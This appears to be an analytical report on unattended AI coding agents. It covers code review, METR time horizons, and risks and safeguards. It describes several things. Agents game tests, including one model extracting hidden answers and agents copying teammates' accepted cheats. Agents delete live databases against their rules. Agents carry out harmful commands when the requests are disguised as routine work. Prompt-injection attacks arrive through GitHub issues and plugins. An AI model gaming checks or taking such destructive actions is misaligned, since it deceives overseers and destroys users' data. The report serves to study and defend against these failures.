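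*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback from reviewers on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in its sample, so the reasons for many rejections remain unknown. Some of the reasons reviewers did give, including excessive size and a lack of confidence in AI, appeared only for agents' work.

Agent-written changes that do get a human review seem to need somewhat more of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that bot comments can also make a review look more thorough than it was.

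Merged changes from agents don't appear to cause more bugs than those from humans. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' had similar or lower rates of later defects, though most differences were insignificant. These changes had all passed whatever review the projects used, so the comparison can't show what would happen without review.

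Cursor has more recent figures, from its cloud agents in June 2026. Of every 100 one-turn conversations, about 33 led to a pull request, and 22 of those were merged (67%). Of every 100 conversations with 12 or more turns, more than 80 led to a pull request, and about 47 of those were merged (59%). The longer conversations produced roughly twice as many merged pull requests, but three times as many unmerged ones, about 33 compared with 11. They also take more of the developer's time. Longer conversations may involve harder tasks, so the extra turns may not be what lowers the merge rate.

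All the GitHub studies share some weaknesses. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the visible traces of agent activity are incomplete, come from very different agents and change quickly. The Python study's data end in November 2025, before several generations of better models came out. Its merge rates also don't separate overnight runs from work that a developer supervised.

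### The argument for ending human review

Requiring human approval may achieve little if people barely read agents' code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now serve every purpose of human review faster and at lower cost.

He first argues that human review achieves little. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and a change often waits more than a day for useful comments. Earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep errors in logic. An agent can read the complete files, the tests and the history of the code, then fix a problem instead of just describing it. It can also write explanations to keep colleagues informed.

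Monperrus calls having agents write code that people must review "a dead end". Agents' mistakes are hard to see in code that looks plausible and passes its tests, so people approve it as a formality. The backlog of code to review also grows as agents write faster. He proposes having an independent agent review each change and call in a person when that agent is uncertain or the change exceeds a set level of risk. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. An agent's approval would be enough for most bug fixes, library updates, reorganised code and small features.

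There is better evidence that human review is weak than that agents can replace it. Monperrus reports no new experiment, and the two studies he relies on most for the quality of AI review date from 2022 and 2023. He also notes that agents can solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, but solving a problem is a different skill from noticing that someone else's plausible solution is wrong.

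The writer and the reviewer may share blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests having models that specialise in security approve changes on security grounds. To catch faults that a single reviewer misses, he suggests requiring several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree. The benefit of adding reviewers depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 30% still get through. Monperrus also acknowledges that prompt injection remains unsolved, so an attacker could hide text in a pull request that causes the reviewing agent to approve it.

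Another concern is who answers for a harmful change. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require human review of every pull request. The company StrongDM, by contrast, tells its agents that people must not review code. Monperrus proposes that a named person remain responsible for regulated code, and that teams address ethical questions when they set requirements and monitor the released product. But that person's approval could also become a formality if they don't have time to study the change.

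Developers also learn how their software works by reviewing code. Half of the developers Newman and colleagues asked agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. Some 71% said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent. People need to know the codebase to judge those matters, and Horthy's team found it hard to step in after months of not reading the code. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some informal exchange of knowledge and suggests mentoring and pair programming instead, but these would use up some of the time saved.

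The dispute is often about which changes are routine. Monperrus counts library updates as routine, but a library update caused Spotify's production failure. A human reviewer would probably have missed that fault too, since such an update may change only a version number. For changes like this, a gradual release and a quick way to undo it may protect users better than another reviewer.

### When the reviewers are volunteers

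A company can slow down its own agents, but volunteers who maintain an open-source project can't control how many pull requests strangers send. Checking a change may also take them far longer than it took the sender to request it from an agent. *More Effort or a Different Model?* cites a developer who used agents to send a project as many pull requests in three days as they had sent it unaided in the previous three years.

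Some maintainers seem to cope by not reading such pull requests, which may help explain why so many close without human attention. Projects have also begun to set rules. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), they generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. Projects with these policies tend to have more disclosure and longer review discussions. The discussions may improve the code, but they also take more of the volunteers' time.

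Monperrus expects agent reviewers to relieve maintainers, whose projects can die when nobody has time to review contributions. An agent could filter out duplicates and changes that fail their tests, if someone pays for it. But *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* also lists large or unwanted features among the main reasons for rejection. Maintainers would still have to decide which features they want and are willing to look after for years.

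## Does the work stay sound over a long run?

An agent that misreads the specification in the first hour of an overnight run may spend the rest of the night building on the mistake. The risk grows with the length of the run, because more of the work depends on earlier work.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before and succeeds 99% of the time. The job succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a check repairs half of the failures, each step's effective success rate rises to 99.5%, and the job's chance of success rises to about 61%.

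| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Agents do finish long jobs, even though a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. By this calculation, an agent that is right 99% of the time would almost never finish one, but the calculation leaves out two things.

Most errors aren't permanent. An agent that mistypes a command gets an error message and tries again. The important rate is that of unnoticed errors, which can be far lower than the overall error rate.

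Second, the steps aren't independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So many of its failures came from something in the task that it couldn't do rather than from bad luck.

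This limits how much a Ralph loop can gain by retrying. If every task had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would solve 88% of them. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, three attempts solve only about 63%.

The calculation also doesn't apply when an agent spends the night on many short, unrelated jobs, such as separate bug reports. Most of Asana's test files didn't depend on each other, so a 1% failure rate would have spoiled only about 1% of the files. METR likewise treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

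### What a time horizon measures

To estimate time horizons, METR hires professionals to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

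A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knew the code would usually be quicker.

In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% time horizon of about one hour. The shorter figure is often more useful for overnight work. On tasks like METR's, a developer who wanted four in five jobs done correctly would have had to assign jobs that an expert could do in about an hour.

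Compounding errors alone would produce a smaller gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. An agent whose steps each succeed 99% of the time has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69, about three times as many. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 14 times the 80% one. The gap is wider partly because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest, and partly because of METR's method. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the February figures, the ratio would fall from 14 to between four and five.

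### How far to trust the long estimates

METR has since lowered its 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. In March it fixed a mistake in its analysis, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the newer estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally. Understanding AI quotes her colleague David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

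METR's estimates of long time horizons are noisy because it has few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced METR's current task set in January 2026, lists 228 tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the rest rely on estimates. When a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, the results give little evidence of where it would start to fail. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

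Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more. For example, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

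Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid early doublings in task length may have made progress look faster than it was.

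METR has since tried to extend its measurements. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models came close, though. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

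### Ordinary work is messier than a benchmark

METR chooses self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and can be graded by a program, and it acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) covers figures OpenAI published on work its own researchers delegated to agents, which completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on model training but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference (running a trained model).

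In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that if METR's trend held, the best models in September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

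The comparison is less reliable than it looks. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability. It is not a METR measurement, and it is well inside the range that METR calls unreliable. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would badly distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a developer planning an overnight run should probably expect less than METR's chart suggests, especially for work with vague instructions.

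The length of task that agents can handle also depends on the skill involved. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models had poor vision. The finding predates the current models, but it may help explain why Blahunka's agents needed so many takes to record videos of his app.

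### What happens to code that agents keep changing

Each METR task is scored once, at the end. Software that agents extend for months can also deteriorate gradually, because any change may break an older feature. Suppose agents merge 36 changes a night, and each has a 1% chance of breaking something that no test covers. The product would gain a hidden fault about every three nights, or about 11 a month, even though almost every change looked fine.

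The long projects described earlier had such problems. Fixed bugs came back in *Fusepoint*, poor decisions spread through the code that Horthy's team abandoned, and Spotify's agent sometimes went beyond its instructions. People also break old features and copy bad patterns, and none of these cases includes a team of people building the same software, so they don't show whether agents' code decays faster than human code.

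A new feature's tests can keep later changes from breaking it, but only if agents leave those tests alone and the tests cover what users care about.

### When the harness changes under the agent

The software around the model may also change during a project. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of these changes. The researchers ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model stayed the same throughout, so any consistent difference had to come from the harness.

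The later releases did not fix measurably more bugs than the earlier ones, and early versions sometimes did better, but the later ones used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs and use more tokens, while releases devoted mostly to repairs used more tokens without fixing more bugs. Quality dropped most often when releases changed context management or the part of the harness that communicates with the model. Context management matters more in long runs than in short ones because it determines what information is still available to the agent after several hours.

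All of the researchers' examples of lower quality had passed the harness project's own automated checks, which test whether the harness works as a program, not whether an agent using it still solves problems.

Fifty tasks are too few to detect small improvements, since each task is worth two percentage points. The tasks are also single bug fixes, so a feature that helps an agent through a ten-hour job might make no difference to them. Newer releases may also be designed for newer models than the one tested. Harnesses can still matter, since Yan and colleagues got large gains from a different harness with the same model. But the result does show that an update can make an agent more expensive without making it better.

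Some harnesses install updates automatically, so users may not notice them. The five harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At those rates, a five-month project like Holloran's would see roughly 30 to 400 versions. Users who blame the model for a sudden decline may be overlooking a harness update, and some have responded by staying on an older version of the harness. Anyone who runs agents every night could keep a few finished tasks with known answers and rerun them before accepting an update.

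### Passing the tests without doing the work

False success, in which the tests pass but the work is wrong, is harder to notice than an error that stops the agent, because it leaves no sign of a problem. It can be an honest mistake, as when an agent misunderstands the request and writes tests that share the misunderstanding. The code may also do what it should but be hard to maintain. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, because of code quality and broken conventions.

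Agents also sometimes game the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In the rounding example, an agent could make the checkout code return the price the test expects for that one order. The test would pass, but every other customer would still see the wrong discount.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found so much cheating that it couldn't settle on a time horizon. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate versions built to reveal information about the hidden tests.

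| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| :- | -: | -: |
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The spread still matters to developers because a harness that only checks whether the tests pass counts every successful cheat as finished work, as the last row does. METR searches for cheating automatically and then has several people review the suspicious runs, which takes far more effort than most teams put into an overnight job. It adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

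### How cheating spreads between agents

When many agents work in the same set-up, one can copy another's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

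Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, then put agents in teams that shared a record of the code each member had submitted, labelled as accepted or rejected by the tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. He traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Similar sentences must be common in the instructions people write for overnight runs.

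Once agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These cheats came from live teammates, so some of the difference could reflect teams that were more inclined to cheat from the start. Another experiment set the number of accepted cheats in the record, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
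| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. He suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, since they copied an accepted cheat far more often than the same cheat marked as rejected. He also suggests that even rejected code shows agents a method that works.

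In the experiments on new tasks, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing one long conversation with many short ones, as a Ralph loop does, might therefore stop most of the habit from carrying over, but it wouldn't remove a cheat from the repository, where the next agent could read it.

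Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. On the second problem, every agent followed the rule.

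Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating. In one of the team experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning did much less once the tests had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated. The timing of the warning seems to matter, so a team would do better to have agents report a bad test before anyone passes it.

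Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in real projects. Every problem had a faulty test that code couldn't pass without cheating, which gave the agents more reason to cheat than most tasks do. He also tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats much more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These findings don't show that any one company's agents are immune.

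Something similar has happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes Google DeepMind agents that were proving theorems. One found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The platform added the accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. A software repository that merges whatever passes CI could spread a cheat in the same way.

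### What makes longer runs succeed

Because errors compound, an unreliable agent is more likely to finish a long job correctly if it tests its work in small batches. In the earlier example of a job with 100 dependent steps, the chance of success is about 60% if a perfect test checks the work only at the end and the agent may redo the whole job once. The chance rises to about 91% if the agent works in ten batches of ten steps, with a perfect test after each batch and one retry of any batch that fails. Small batches help because the agent redoes ten steps after a failure instead of 100, and it catches the error before starting the next batch.

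Test quality matters as much as batch size. If the test after each batch catches only half the failures, the chance drops from 91% to 58%. All these figures assume a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, which is too optimistic for tasks an agent always fails.

Yan and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this, since small planned changes and a separate tester worked better than telling the same agent to continue. A test that the agent can neither read nor edit is harder to game, although hiding the tests wasn't always enough with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a test is wrong, the agent needs a way to report it that doesn't count as failing. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note saying the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

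Agents can also finish longer tasks as models get stronger. METR's 50% horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three months from 2024 onwards on the current set of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents at the company are taking on more complex work and succeeding more often. It says that, under human direction, they can now carry out some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 46% success rate that OpenAI published two months later covers a wider mix of delegated work, so agents that can complete some tasks lasting days can still fail at many shorter ones.

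## What damage can an unwatched agent do, and how is it limited?

A mistake in an agent's code usually sits in a pull request until someone merges it, but a mistaken command takes effect at once. If the agent fixing the checkout's rounding bug can also reach the shop's live database, one wrong command could delete every order before anyone has read the fix.

Damage can come from three sources. An agent can make a mistake with access that someone gave it. It can follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it reads. Or a stranger can use a credential that leaks from the agent's machine, such as a password or an access token (a long code that a program uses in place of a password).

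Running unattended makes all of these worse. Nobody is there to refuse a bad command, and hours may pass before anyone sees the result. An attacker can choose when to attack and try again if the first attempt fails. A stolen credential keeps working until it expires or someone cancels it.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.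 Crane had created that token for adding and removing web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

The volume held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds, required no confirmation, and also erased the backups stored in the same volume. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By Monday, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

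Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict what an access token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the broadest kind was the easiest to create.

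Crane doesn't say whether anyone was watching the agent, but a watcher would have made little difference, because few people could read and interrupt a command in nine seconds. A required approval might have saved the database. A token with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion would have saved it too, and both also work when nobody is awake.

The agent made the deletion even though Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own rules both warned against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Crane's conclusion doesn't depend on it, though. He argues that the services agents connect to must enforce the limits, because a model may not follow written instructions.

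Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The same month, Willison (2025) quoted Yegge as saying that an agent with access to his production systems had wiped a database password and locked his network.

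In December 2025, an agent running with an engineer's full credentials tore down a production service at Amazon Web Services. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, was unavailable for 13 hours in one of the company's mainland China regions, according to Docker. Amazon blames user error, not AI. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, considers that explanation incomplete. Both may be right, since a person gave the agent the access and the agent misused it.

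Nobody knows how common such accidents are, because there is no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, reviewed similar accidents and found that the agent's aim was usually correct and routine, such as clearing a cache, and that the damage came from a mistake in the details of a command. Such a mistake may explain a September incident in which an agent deleted 48,000 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to links that make one folder appear inside another, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports the allegation that the agent was Claude Code. Competent engineers make the same kinds of errors, as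 Adversa AI points out, but an agent doesn't pause before a step it can't undo.

### Hostile text in bug reports and libraries

A language model receives its user's instructions and everything else it reads as text, and it doesn't always tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in text the model will read. On a public project, anyone can file a bug report or comment on a pull request, so an agent that handles these overnight reads text from strangers. Attackers can also use outside libraries and plugins, because the agent may read their documentation or run their code.

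Researchers at Noma Security got GitHub's agent workflows to leak data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one (Levi, *GitLost*). A repository can also look harmless when a developer first inspects it and still put the agent and the developer's credentials at risk, as 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, demonstrated with Claude Code (eWeek, *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, 2026).

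Plugins can change after a developer has approved them, so developers often "pin" a plugin to one exact version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let the owner of a plugin's repository replace a pinned version with malicious code, without the user clicking anything.

Attackers already target automation on a large scale. On 1 September 2026 someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments containing hidden commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, explains that the attack wasn't aimed specifically at AI agents. It worked only where a project's scripts inserted the text directly into a command, and the security company Radware found evidence of that in two cases. An agent may be open to more kinds of attack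 because it can act on plain English.

### An unauthorised release at 3:26 a.m.

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, had a security failure that involved both hostile text and a leaked credential. In December 2025 the company set up a Claude agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker could therefore use a report to run their own commands, and from there reach a separate job that held the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

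Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't deal with it until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong access token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. The management page showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had finished.

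Eight days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline replaced it at 11:23 a.m. For those eight hours, anyone who installed the tool also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program they hadn't asked for. Cline says the release contained no malicious code and nobody took user data. An attacker could have used the same access to install something that stole passwords.

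An agent made the break-in possible, but people left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days and then deleted the wrong token. Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens and now checks that old credentials have stopped working. It also plans to give any future automation read-only access and no way to run commands. Limits like these would have contained the problem even if nobody had read the report.

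Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, describes two attack campaigns that used stolen developer credentials to take secrets and tamper with automated workflows. Smith names the settings of AI coding assistants as one of the blind spots the campaigns exposed. A computer that runs agents all night is an attractive target if it stays logged in to many services, and attackers can use credentials stolen from it without the agent's help.

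### Harmful requests disguised as routine work

Models are supposed to refuse requests that would damage a system. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether they still refuse when the request looks like ordinary engineering. It uses an existing collection of risky operations, with 25 scenarios and 30 operations in each. Some operations are given as code to run and others are described in words.

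The researchers first asked each agent for the operation directly. They then had another model present it as a step in a routine job, such as testing or investigating a crash. If that failed, the model revised the request based on what had gone wrong, in up to two rounds of four versions each. A checker looked for the harmful effect in records of commands and changed files, so an agent's own description didn't count.

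| Agent | Form of the operation | Carried out when asked directly | Carried out after disguise and revisions |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 | Code | 79.7% | 96.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 | Description | 80.4% | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 69.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Description | 61.4% | 86.9% |
| Average of 12 other set-ups | Code | 44.4% | 73.6% |
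| Average of 12 other set-ups | Description | 28.0% | 53.9% |

The paper's text presents 44.4% and 28.0% as refusal rates, but in its detailed results these figures match the average shares of operations that agents carried out when asked directly. The actual average refusal rates for those 12 set-ups were about 34% for code and 52% for descriptions.

Codex and Claude Code carried out most of the operations even without a disguise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that some of the operations do little harm, so an agent may have no good reason to refuse them. Much of the later increase in completed operations came from revising the attempts and trying again. In one set-up, disguise alone cut refusals from 38% to 8% but raised the share of completed operations by less than one percentage point. Revisions raised that share from 61% to 94%. An agent that responds to every new bug report through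 the night would give an attacker many chances to revise.

The models in the study are about a year old, and the tests ran in isolated containers rather than on real company systems. The harmful request came from the agent's user, so the study didn't measure what happens when an agent finds hostile text while doing something else. The closest real equivalent to the test is a set-up in which a stranger's bug report becomes the agent's task.

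Anthropic commissioned a more recent test, specifically of prompt injection, from a company called Trajectory Labs and published the results. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% of the time when an automatic reviewer screened its actions. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with no extra safeguards, and none succeeded in auto mode.

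That is a large difference, but Anthropic paid for the comparison, which left out protections built into both companies' own browser tools. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so attacks adapted to the newer models might succeed more often. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a perfect result would not rule out a failure rate of up to about 4%.

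### Restricting what an agent can reach

The most dependable safeguards make harmful actions impossible or easy to reverse, rather than relying on a model to recognise danger. Each leaves gaps, so developers combine them.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sandbox | Damage to files and programs outside it | Damage through credentials or connections available inside it |
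| Network limits | Contact with unapproved addresses | Leaks through an approved service |
| Separate account that can't merge | An agent approving its own changes | Commands that take effect without a merge |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Access to unrelated systems, and later use of a stolen credential | Misuse within their limits before they expire |
| Project-trust prompt | Use of settings and tools from an unfamiliar project | Hostile text in a project the developer trusts |
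| Automatic approval by a classifier | Many actions that look destructive or go beyond the request | Actions it misjudges, and bad code inside the project |
| Audit log | Disputes about what happened | Damage already done |
| Spending cap | Runaway use of a paid service | Cheap but destructive commands |
| Stop switch | Further work by the agent | Deletions already made and credentials already stolen |

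A sandbox alone might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. If the sandbox had contained the file with Railway's access token and let the agent connect to Railway, the deletion would still have gone through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and network access weakens the isolation. A developer who gets tired of this work may gradually loosen the sandbox's restrictions.

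A separate account for the agent limits what it can do to the shared code, as long as the agent can't reach a more powerful account. Holloran's workers had their own restricted account, but his personal login was on the same machine. Short-lived credentials likewise give little protection if an old permanent one is still in a file the agent can read.

Railway now recommends connecting agents through a service that asks the user which projects to share and issues short-lived access tokens that aren't stored on the user's disk. The agent can use only a fixed set of tools. It can still do damage by using a permitted tool on the wrong project, and the user may have shared more projects than the task needs. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection in writing that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

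With a project-trust prompt, the developer decides whether an agent may rely on a project before it starts work there. Codex, Copilot and Claude Code all added controls of this kind in August 2026, according to *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*. The digest criticizes vendors for letting agents run longer before providing the supervision, spending limits and audit trails that long runs need. A trust prompt interrupts developers less than approving every command, but they must decide at the start, when they know least about what the agent will encounter overnight.

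### Should a person approve every command?

Approval prompts let people stop a mistake before the agent makes it. A single refusal would have stopped the agent at PocketOS. But prompts hold up an overnight run, and people who see enough of them stop reading them. Developers can turn the prompts off completely, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends doing so only in an isolated environment.

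Auto mode, Anthropic's compromise, lets routine actions such as reading files or editing them inside the project go ahead without a check, since a developer can review the edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither a persuasive explanation nor a hostile web page can influence it directly. Its fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then decides whether to block it.

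The best evidence against manual prompts comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who became less vigilant as they saw more prompts. They blocked the planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and neither blocked another 110. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding their approval to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

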